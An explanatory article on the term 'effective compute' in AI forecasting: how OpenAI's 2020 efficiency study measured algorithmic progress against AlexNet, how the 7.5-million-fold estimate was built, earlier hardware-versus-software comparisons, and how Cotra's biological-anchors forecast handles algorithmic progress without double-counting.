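# Effective compute in AI forecasting: where the term came from and what different authors mean by it

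## What a compute-equivalent measure is

Effective compute is a measure of progress in training artificial intelligence. It combines how much computation developers used to train a system and how good their methods were into one number, expressed in units of computation. That number is usually the amount of computation an older method would have needed to produce an equally good system. Forecasters, research institutes and AI companies have all adopted the term since 2020, but they do not all include the same things in it.

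Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. During training a computer feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. A training run is this process from its first step to the finished model. Nearly all of the work consists of adding and multiplying numbers with a decimal point, and one such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total for a run is its physical compute. (FLOP is a count, like kilometres travelled. FLOP per second is the speed of a machine, and writers often mix the two up.)

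In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an OpenAI study, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated the total FLOP used to train an image classifier by multiplying the FLOP for one training image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

Forecasters care about this count because performance tends to improve with it in a regular way. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the compute, data and parameters that went into training. For language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that prediction error falls as a power of training compute, over a range of several factors of ten:

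error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is physical compute, and researchers fit the constants a and b to the results of real runs. If b were 0.05, for example, doubling C would multiply the error by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of about 3.4 percent. If a better training method gave the same cut with no extra compute, it would be equivalent to doubling compute, because a developer could reach the lower error either way.

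A compute-equivalent measure expresses an improvement in methods as an equivalent change in physical compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of times less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one, so a method that needs half as much has an algorithmic efficiency of 2. Compute-equivalent gain applies to a single technique and is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. If a technique improves a model as much as using five times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

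Researchers mostly report improvements in their own field's metric, such as accuracy, a game rating or a translation score. Hernandez and Brown point out that these results can't be combined into an overall measure of progress. Even on one scale, equal steps can differ greatly in size. Going from 89 to 94 percent accuracy removes a little under half of the errors, while going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent, also a gain of five points, leaves one error for every five hundred there were before. Converting improvements into compute at a fixed level of performance gives them a common unit.

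A common unit helps forecasters predict when a capability will arrive. Suppose training a system with today's methods would take 100 times more FLOP than any existing run. Its developers could use 100 times more FLOP, or they could use 10 times more FLOP with methods that are 10 times as efficient. A forecaster who extrapolates only the growth in physical compute will miss the second route and predict too late a date. OpenAI compared the problem to inflation. A fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so compute totals from the two years, like dollar amounts, need to be adjusted before they are compared.

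### The basic identity

The adjustment is a multiplication:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a baseline

The baseline is the year, method or model whose algorithms count as 1. The two factors multiply because developers have more computation available and each unit of it also does more. Physical compute is itself a product:

physical compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

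A run that uses 10^24 FLOP with the baseline methods has an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP. A second run that uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP with methods twice as efficient has an effective compute of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times that of the first. If the threefold increase in FLOP comes from hardware that gives 1.5 times as many FLOP per dollar and a budget twice as large, the sixfold gain is the product of 1.5 for hardware, 2 for budget and 2 for algorithms. Someone who holds the budget fixed would report a threefold gain from the same two runs, and someone interested only in algorithms would report a twofold gain.

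The choice of baseline changes each run's effective compute but not the ratio between them. If the second run's methods count as 1, the second run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 and the first has 5 × 10^23, so the ratio is still 6. This holds as long as the newer methods are better by the same factor at every scale. If their advantage varies with the size of the run, "2 times as efficient" is meaningful only at a stated level of performance.

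The formula simplifies how dollars become compute. The number of FLOP a dollar buys depends on the chips, what cloud companies charge for them, and how much of their theoretical speed is used in a real training run. Hernandez and Brown treat spending and parallelisation as a single factor because buying more chips allows a bigger run only if researchers know how to make them all work on one model at once.

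Forecasters usually quote these quantities as growth rates, expressed as a yearly multiple (such as 3x a year), as orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, or as a doubling time. One OOM is a factor of ten, so the OOMs per year are the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple. The doubling time in months is 3.61 divided by the OOMs per year.

| Yearly multiple | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
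| 1.5x | 0.18 | 20.5 months |
| 1.9x | 0.28 | 13 months |
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 3.2x | 0.50 | 7.2 months |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

OOMs are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying. In the example above, 3x and 2x become 0.48 and 0.30 OOMs, which add up to 0.78 OOMs, or 6x. OOMs also make large changes look small. For example, half an OOM a year for four years is 2 OOMs, which is a hundredfold increase.

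### Measures from before deep learning

Researchers in other fields were multiplying hardware gains by software gains well before the current wave of neural networks. Jardin (2003), in *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*, plotted thirty years of progress in simulating nuclear fusion as a rise in "effective speed", which came from both faster machines and better algorithms. In a better-known example, quoted in *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011), the German mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for about 1,000x of this and better algorithms for about 43,000x, according to insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

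The example is only one problem, though, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought it very likely that it was chosen to show a large speed-up. She wrote her survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know how quickly AI systems might improve once their intelligence depended on algorithms they could work on themselves, and she looked to the record of existing algorithms for a first idea. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware.

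In much of Grace's data on chess and Go, however, the ratings reflected both better programs and faster computers. She estimated how much of the overall improvement faster hardware alone would have brought, and credited the rest to software.

The result then depends on the hardware estimate, and estimates for chess vary widely. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By one older book's estimate, a sixfold increase in speed lets a program look one move deeper, and experiments with the program Belle found that each extra level of depth added around 200 points. Together these imply about 77 points for each doubling of speed. The folklore on chess forums was 60 points, and Grace's own comparison of rating lists gave only 0 to 30. If speed doubles every two years, hardware explains nearly 40 of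 the 50 yearly points at 77 points per doubling, 30 at 60 points per doubling, and at most 15 on Grace's comparison. She called the estimates very noisy, and consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress.

Go programs improved by about one stone (one step of handicap) a year for three decades. Doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points, and fewer at higher levels, which was again consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the improvement. Grace concluded that, in the areas where she could compare them, algorithmic gains had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. Algorithms would then account for between a third and half of total progress.

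A figure calculated by subtraction also includes any errors in the data. At the start of 2012, for instance, the ratings of all the top engines on one chess list fell by around 200 points, even though the older programs still existed. Grace attributed the drop to a change in the list's methods.

She worried more about selection, because people keep records on problems where progress is fast and publish them when they have something to promote. One example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false settings that make a logical formula true. Regular competitions that timed programs on fixed hardware showed gains of 5 to 15 percent a year, while retrospective surveys, on problems that researchers chose afterwards, showed much faster progress. She advised readers to treat many of the estimates as "optimistic rather than representative". AI Impacts, a research group that keeps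 a summary of her findings, notes that nobody has updated them for developments since 2013, and that machine learning has progressed faster since then.

One remedy Grace suggested was to run historical algorithms on modern hardware. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, had already done this for mixed-integer programming, which can be used, for example, to find a company's cheapest plan that meets a list of constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. In late 2007 Bixby recompiled twelve released versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, for one set of identical machines. He ran each version on the same 1,892 real-world problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. For each pair of consecutive versions he averaged the ratios of the solving times, and he multiplied these averages together to get a total speed-up of more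 than 29,000x, none of it from hardware. Later versions of a second solver, Gurobi, added another 16.2x by 2012.

Hernandez and Brown fitted a trend to this record and found that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. They estimated a hardware gain of about 1,500x over the same period from Moore's law, the rough doubling of transistor density every two years. The combined software gain was around 470,000x.

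Bixby used the same hardware throughout, so he did not have to guess, as Grace did, how much of the speed-up came from faster machines. Hernandez and Brown note that the benchmark's designer was the chief executive of Gurobi and had a reason to want large numbers. The time limit, however, makes the speed-up look smaller, because a problem that would have taken an old version a month was counted as taking 30,000 seconds. The 29,000x figure chains together eleven averages, each comparing two versions and leaving out the problems that neither could solve, so it does not describe the speed-up on any one fixed set of problems.

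The smooth trend also hides uneven progress. The largest single jump, more than 10x, came in 1998, when the CPLEX team went through some thirty years of published theory, hardly any of which had reached commercial solvers, and built as much of it as they could into the product. A benchmark of released software dates an idea to the year it ships, which may be decades after someone had it. A fast trend can also stop. For ordinary linear programming, which has no whole-number constraints, Bixby measured a gain of 3,300x from algorithms and 1,600x from machines between 1988 and 2004. Between 2004 and 2012, when he was writing, he saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms.

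So 13 months shouldn't be read as the normal pace of software progress, because Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where measured algorithmic progress was greater over the period. Thompson and Sherry (2022) went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to get a wider sample. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, they complained that bold claims about how fast algorithms improve have often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems.

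The solvers Bixby studied either find the best plan or run out of time, so everyone agrees on when they have finished. Neural networks have no such point, because their error keeps falling as training goes on. Hernandez and Brown therefore had to choose one, and they used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, a newer network could reach that accuracy with 44 times less compute.

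## OpenAI's 2020 efficiency study and the 7.5-million-fold estimate

The 44x that Hernandez and Brown reported in May 2020 is a fairly simple measurement. They also combined the data behind it with an earlier OpenAI trend to estimate, with much less certainty, that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018.

### Counting the compute to match AlexNet

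Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, as their target. Its top-5 accuracy was 79.1 percent, meaning that the correct label was among its five best guesses for that share of the test pictures. They trained AlexNet and fourteen later networks from public code on the same 1.28 million pictures and recorded how many epochs (full passes through the training pictures) each one took to reach the target. For a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, they used figures from its designers.

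By their count AlexNet used 0.77 billion FLOP per picture and took 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, used 0.39 billion and took 4. The number of pictures is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison:

(0.77 × 90) ÷ (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44

A 44-fold gain is about five and a half doublings, and Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, because a cheaper chip doesn't reduce the number of operations a network needs. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy would therefore be about 480 times cheaper.

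A network can save compute by learning in fewer epochs or by doing less work in each one. Hernandez and Brown gave both factors for every network that held the efficiency record for a time:

| Network | Year | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving in FLOP per epoch | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
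| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed only 8 epochs to match its accuracy. The ShuffleNets learned more slowly, and most of their savings came from using less compute per image. The trend includes only networks that set a record for efficiency, and some of the others were less efficient than AlexNet. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but used 38 percent more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

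Hernandez and Brown attributed an efficiency gain of at least 4.3x to sparsity (leaving out many of the connections between layers) and up to 5.8x to batch normalisation and residual connections, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train. EfficientNet, whose designers used an automated search to find a good architecture, added 1.8x. These factors multiply to roughly 44, but Hernandez and Brown ran only a few of the experiments that could separate them, and they warned that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

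### How much the 44x depends on small choices

AlexNet's accuracy barely improved in its last epochs of training. After 62 of 90 epochs, it had reached 78.8 percent accuracy, which was 99.6 percent of its final score. If its creators had stopped there, the baseline would have used about a third less compute, and the measured efficiency gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Hernandez and Brown noted this in a footnote but saw no way to correct for it without making the measure much more complicated.

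The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered even more. Under the usual schedule it drops tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the networks matched AlexNet at epoch 31, just after the drop. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate gradually for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This often raised measured efficiency by 2 to 4x and barely changed final accuracy.

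Other choices made the gain look smaller. Designers had tuned only AlexNet for 79.1 percent accuracy, the level it reached. The later networks were designed for higher accuracy and would probably have reached 79.1 percent sooner if tuned for it. The public version of AlexNet also seems to start from better initial parameters than the original, which makes the baseline look more efficient.

The estimate also depends on the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise at the accuracy of a stronger network, ResNet-50 (92.9 percent), and found a 10x fall in four years, or a doubling every 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to their earlier figure of 16 months. But they tested only two targets. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a statistical study of a hundred vision models by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the pace can vary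 by about a factor of ten with the target. An old network can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. If the target is hard, the old network may need almost unlimited compute, and nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Epoch AI estimated a doubling every 9 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, so the 16-month figure is well within its range.

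### Why dollars give a different answer

Organisations that train models care mostly about cost, which can fall much faster than the FLOP count. In DawnBench, a public contest to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy, entrants cut the training cost from an initial $2,323 to $12.60, or 184x, in less than a year. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy had fallen by only about 10x over four years.

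Hernandez and Brown listed four improvements that a dollar figure combines: better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing, and fuller use of the chips' capacity. A chip that sits idle half the time costs as much to rent as a busy one, so keeping it busy halves the cost of a training run without changing the run's FLOP count.

Dividing the 184x cost reduction by the 10x algorithmic gain doesn't isolate the contribution of everything else, because the two figures cover different periods. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 17 months, it improves about 1.6x in a year, while Moore's law adds about 1.4x. Together they account for 2.3x, which leaves a factor of 80 unexplained. Cloud prices and better use of the chips presumably explain much of it, and perhaps nobody had tried very hard to keep the original cost down. Treating the 184x as algorithmic efficiency and then multiplying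 it by a hardware trend would count the hardware gains twice.

### Multiplying by 300,000

The figure for growth in physical compute comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000x since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months.

The trend runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. For most systems, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the published design. When a paper gave too little detail, they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they assumed was used, usually a third. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies both methods to AlexNet and gets 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) AlphaGo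 Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, according to Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), so it took a little over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to get each estimate right within a factor of 2 or 3.

To combine the two trends, Hernandez and Brown had to justify multiplying growth that ends with a Go program by an efficiency gain in sorting photographs. They did this partly by definition. They limited the estimate to training runs near the largest size seen in 2018, so that the 300,000x applied automatically. For efficiency they used ShuffleNet's 25x, because EfficientNet's 44x only arrived in 2019:

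300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

They then had to say what the product meant. They imagined taking a 2012 model and "scaling it up" until it could do what the systems of 2018 did. Its developers could add compute, parameters, enough data to avoid overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely to cope with new ones) and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The effective compute of a 2018 run is then the physical compute that the enlarged 2012 model would need. Its growth is the product of two ratios:

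- the FLOP of the largest 2018 run, divided by the FLOP of the largest 2012 run (300,000)
- the FLOP the enlarged 2012 model would need, divided by the FLOP the 2018 model needs (25)

AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days therefore count as 46,500 at 2012 methods.

Hernandez and Brown had started with a different question, which they describe in a footnote. They wanted to know what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a very large amount of compute. Nobody can observe that, and the closest test they could think of would be very expensive. It would involve hiring clever physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern machine learning, keeping recent results from them, and seeing what they came up with.

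The choice affects what the number means. An elite team with thousands of times more compute would have run more experiments and probably found some of the later improvements itself, so its disadvantage against 2018 would be smaller than 25x. In the "scale up" version, nobody in 2012 learns anything from the extra compute. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objected that people misread such comparisons as separating the progress due to cheap compute from the progress due to clever thinking. The commenter argued that researchers would never have found most of the clever ideas if compute had stayed at its old price. The 25x fairly measures how much less compute the newer method needs, but it can't show that algorithms would have improved that much without cheaper compute.

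In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Hernandez said it was clear that the two trends should multiply, but "not clear how to multiply them". After measuring the efficiency trend, he took quite a while to settle on the "scale up" version.

### Splitting the total into hardware, spending and algorithms

Hernandez and Brown drew the estimate as a chart with three parts: hardware, spending together with parallelisation, and algorithms. They didn't print a value for each part, but the values can be calculated from their method. For hardware they assumed the original Moore's law, a doubling every two years, which OpenAI had calculated in 2018 would yield 7x over the period. Dividing the 300,000x growth in compute by 7 leaves about 43,000x for spending and parallelisation.

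| Component | Growth, 2012–2018 | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (assumed Moore's law) | 7x | 0.85 |
| Spending and parallelisation | about 43,000x | 4.63 |
| Algorithms | 25x | 1.40 |
| Effective compute | 7.5 million x | 6.88 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, two-thirds of the growth came from developers running more chips for longer, a fifth from algorithms, and about an eighth from better hardware.

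The hardware row is the least certain of the three. The original version of *AI and compute*, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, assumed an 18-month doubling time, which gave 12x instead of 7x. Carey used a range, from a tenfold fall in the cost of computation every 4 years (the long-run trend) to a tenfold fall every 12 years (the recent trend). Over five and a half years, these rates give about 24x and 3x. The choice of hardware figure doesn't change the 7.5 million, because a lower hardware figure means a proportionally higher spending figure.

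Spending is limited, which changes what a forecaster should expect next. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, it would reach $20 billion, which he took as the limit for a technology company, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP, in 5 to 6 years. The trend had to slow down, and it did. Hernandez later said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that spending was growing by perhaps 2 to 4x a year.

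The line between spending and algorithms is blurry too. According to OpenAI, until about 2016 adding chips to a training run soon stopped helping. Researchers then found ways round this, such as processing much larger batches of examples at once. These were discoveries about training methods, but in the chart they count towards spending and parallelisation. Counting them as algorithmic progress instead would make the algorithms row larger and leave the total unchanged.

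### What the 25x leaves out

Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper "more speculative" than the rest and listed its weaknesses. The most serious is that they defined effective compute at one level of performance and measured efficiency at another. Their definition is based on the compute needed to bring a 2012 model up to the standard of 2018, but the 25x is the reduction in compute needed to match the accuracy AlexNet had already reached in 2012.

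Hernandez and Brown thought the true figure was probably higher, because the first system to do something new often needs far less compute than older methods would have. Enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing system, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo might easily have taken 1,000 times more compute, or worse. AlexNet was also a large advance on earlier image classifiers, but it scores 1 in their data because the measurement starts with it. They suggested that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100x or more, but they left this out of the 7.5 million. They also cautioned that some comparisons with old methods give an astronomical number that may not mean much, and in those cases they advised looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

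Fitting a scaling law to the older method and extending it to the newer method's performance would bring the measurement closer to the definition, but the result may still depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain it studies to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to the transformer, and describes that gain as scale-dependent. If gains in vision or Go also depend on scale, a factor measured on small image classifiers may not hold for a run 300,000 times larger.

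Training efficiency had improved faster on the few other tasks that Hernandez and Brown looked at than on image classification. The clearest case is English-to-French translation, where an early neural system, Seq2Seq, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. Three years later, a transformer passed Seq2Seq's score about 20 percent of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, so it needed about 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero about a year later with 8 times less compute. OpenAI retrained its own system for the video game Dota 2 to the same level two months later with 5 times less compute, although changes to the game during training accounted for part of the original compute.

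Hernandez called the 25x estimate a lower bound mainly because it leaves out new capabilities, and he also cited the translation result. But these comparisons are a small sample, chosen from fields with heavy investment and obvious progress, and the Go and Dota figures each come from one research group over a short period. Hernandez and Brown expected efficiency to improve at similar rates on similar tasks, but left open whether it would improve much on other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning.

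The study's choice to count only the final training run works in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the compute used to find the method. EfficientNet came out of an automated architecture search, which can take a lot of compute. OpenAI calculated that an earlier search, which trained 12,800 networks, took at least 22 petaflop/s-days, around 4,000 times as much as AlexNet's training run.

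Even a perfect figure for effective compute would measure what went into AI systems rather than how capable they became. Garfinkel had already argued in a guest post for AI Impacts that the 2018 compute trend could just as easily support a pessimistic reading. In the 2020 interview, Arden Koehler asked Hernandez whether exponential inputs had produced only linear progress, which would be a bad sign for the future. He answered that the question has no clear meaning until someone defines the units of progress. He had the impression that growth was exponential, based on the money companies were making with neural networks, but he gave only a few examples.

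### The phrase and the 16-month figure

It isn't clear who first used "effective compute" in this sense. Neither *AI and compute* nor Carey's reply contains the phrase, though Carey came close to the idea by asking when training runs would match the computation of a human brain "given an equally efficient algorithm". Jardin's similar measure, "effective speed", dates from 2003.

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure, which Ajeya Cotra took up in her 2020 forecast, is the doubling time of efficiency. Later authors have often called it the doubling time of effective compute. *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation could affect the economy, cites their paper this way, and Epoch AI describes the 2020 result in the same terms. The two doubling times are equal only if physical compute stays fixed. With physical compute growing tenfold a year, effective compute in the "scale up" sense grew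 about 17x a year and doubled roughly every three months.

The overall pace may not have changed much since then, but training compute now contributes less to it and algorithmic efficiency more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5x a year, half the rate of 2012 to 2018. It puts algorithmic efficiency gains at roughly 2 to 6x a year, compared with the 1.7x implied by a 16-month doubling. Multiplying the two rates gives 10 to 30x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly multiplies hardware, investment and algorithms, and gives a deliberately conservative estimate of 10x.

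## The 2020 biological-anchors forecast

Two months after OpenAI published its efficiency study, Cotra (2020) used the result in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, one of the best-known forecasts of when AI will transform the economy. She estimated when a single AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning one with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and released the report as a draft that did not represent its official view.

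Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, explains that Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The forecast therefore compares the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the FLOP somebody could buy. Cotra counted algorithmic progress as a reduction in the FLOP needed, whereas later authors usually count it as an increase in the FLOP available.

### The requirement with 2020 algorithms

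Cotra began with what she called the "2020 training computation requirements", the physical FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked for reference points in biology, the "anchors" of the title. In the three hypotheses she thought most likely, the anchor is the human brain, which she estimated to run at about 10^15 FLOP per second.

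The brain doesn't change from year to year, so a forecaster who used it as a baseline in 1980 would have arrived at the same number as one in 2020, despite forty years of research. Cotra therefore adjusted the figure for how good the architectures of 2020 seemed to be. Human inventions tend to use 100 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts, but a transformative model wouldn't need every ability that evolution gave the brain. Partly on these grounds, she multiplied the brain figure by ten, to 10^16 FLOP per second. This was a judgement call, and she left a wide range around it.

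She then estimated the model's size. In large networks of the time, each parameter accounted for a fairly steady number of FLOP, and she assumed about 30 per second for a model running at human speed. That gives roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP the model performs per second of its own experience. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether the model did better or worse. The term in brackets is the number of such horizons the training needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra estimated K and α from published training runs. (The "effective" in "effective horizon" has nothing to do with effective compute.)

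Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model with 3 × 10^9 parameters that performs 10^11 FLOP per second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training takes about 6.5 × 10^10 horizons, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. (The draft's formula has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her answer fits 3 × 10^9.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the run would cost $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

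The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It might be about a second if a transformative model can learn mostly by predicting text, but months or years if the model has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, since evolution took a generation to test each small change in that ability. Depending on the horizon, her median for the brain-based hypotheses ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

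The other three hypotheses use different anchors: the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra gave each hypothesis its own rate of algorithmic progress, with a limit on how far that progress could go:

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Limit on improvement | Weight |
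|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100x | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100x | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000x | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000x | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000x | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000x | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent is the chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

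### Lowering the requirement or raising the supply

Let R be the FLOP a transformative run would need with 2020 algorithms. Let A(t) be the algorithmic efficiency of year t relative to 2020, so that A(2020) = 1, and let C(t) be the physical FLOP that the highest-spending project can buy in that year. With the algorithms of year t the run needs only R/A(t), so the project can afford it when

C(t) ≥ R / A(t)

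This is how Cotra set up the problem. Multiplying both sides by A(t), which is always positive, gives

A(t) × C(t) ≥ R

The left side is now effective compute with 2020 as the baseline, and the right side is a fixed target. The two conditions are equivalent, so they are met in the same year.

Suppose the requirement R is 10^34 FLOP and algorithms have become 100 times more efficient. Cotra would lower the requirement to 10^32 physical FLOP. Effective-compute accounting keeps the requirement at 10^34 and counts 10^32 physical FLOP as 10^34 effective FLOP, which is just enough to meet it.

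Making both adjustments is a mistake because it counts algorithmic progress twice. A project with 10^30 physical FLOP has 10^32 effective FLOP. Comparing that with the lowered requirement of 10^32 would make the project look ready when it has 1 percent of the compute it needs. The error is always a factor of A(t), so it grows as algorithms improve.

Counting algorithmic progress twice makes a forecast based on Cotra's inputs about six years earlier. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar that bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 would buy 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and spending to double every two years after that. If the requirement also halves every two years and none of these trends reaches a limit, a project can afford the 10^34 FLOP run in about 2041, or in 2035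 if algorithmic progress is counted twice.

Descriptions of the forecast account for algorithmic progress in two ways, and the blogger Scott Alexander has used both. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* follows Cotra's order, starting with an enormous training requirement, reducing it for algorithmic progress and then asking what the rest would cost. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, says that she found fairly constant growth in "effective FLOPs" and worked out when it would reach the target. Either account is fine by itself, but it is easy to count algorithmic progress twice by combining the reduced requirement from the first with the effective FLOPs from the second. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* helps prevent this by using "physical FLOP" for the product of investment and hardware price-performance, before any adjustment for algorithms.

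A practical advantage of keeping algorithms on the requirement side is that A(t) can differ between targets. If progress didn't slow down, algorithms would be about 1,000 times better by 2040 with a halving time of 2 years, but only about 50 times better with a halving time of 3.5 years. A run of 10^30 physical FLOP in 2040 would then have an effective compute of 10^33 under the medium-horizon hypothesis but 5 × 10^31 under the lifetime hypothesis. Cotra's assumptions therefore don't yield a single figure for effective compute in 2040. A supply-side forecast usually has a single figure, which means its author has assumed that algorithms improve equally fast for every target.

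Cotra treated R as a probability distribution and C(t) as a single path. The chance that a transformative training run is affordable by year t is the share of R's distribution for which R/A(t) is at most C(t). That chance reaches 50 percent in 2052. She rounded this to 2050 as her median for transformative AI itself, and thought reasonable inputs could put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

### The input Cotra studied least

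For algorithmic progress, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time on ImageNet. For Grace's 2013 survey, she relied on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, who thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose halving times of 2 to 3 years for most of her hypotheses, which is slower than the ImageNet rate.

Astral Codex Ten reprints the passage in which she gives her reasons. Image classification and the problems in Grace's survey are narrow, with simple benchmarks that large groups of researchers can work on directly. Nobody can work directly on reducing the compute a transformative model requires, because nobody has trained one. That requirement can fall only as a side effect of other work, for example if a trick that reduces the compute needed to train language models also applies to a transformative model.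 Such a model might also need several abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving its total compute could require separate progress on each.

These are sensible reasons for expecting slower progress, but they don't establish how much slower. Over twenty years, a 16-month halving time cuts the requirement about 33,000-fold, a 2-year halving time about 1,000-fold and a 3-year one about 100-fold. Cotra's adjustment therefore removes 1.5 to 2.5 OOMs of progress from the forecast by 2040, and she based it on judgement, not measurement. She wrote that she had done very little research on the subject and had spent less time on it than on the other main components. She saw "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate than the measured one.

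Cotra also limited how much algorithms could improve in total. At a steady 2-year halving time, progress under the medium-horizon hypothesis would reach its 1,000-fold limit by 2040. A 16-month halving time would bring that date forward to about 2033 without raising the limit, and algorithms would contribute nothing further after that. Cotra made progress level off gradually instead of stopping abruptly, but her assumptions still leave little algorithmic improvement for the second half of the century. She set higher limits for hypotheses with larger compute requirements, reasoning that they left more inefficiency to remove.

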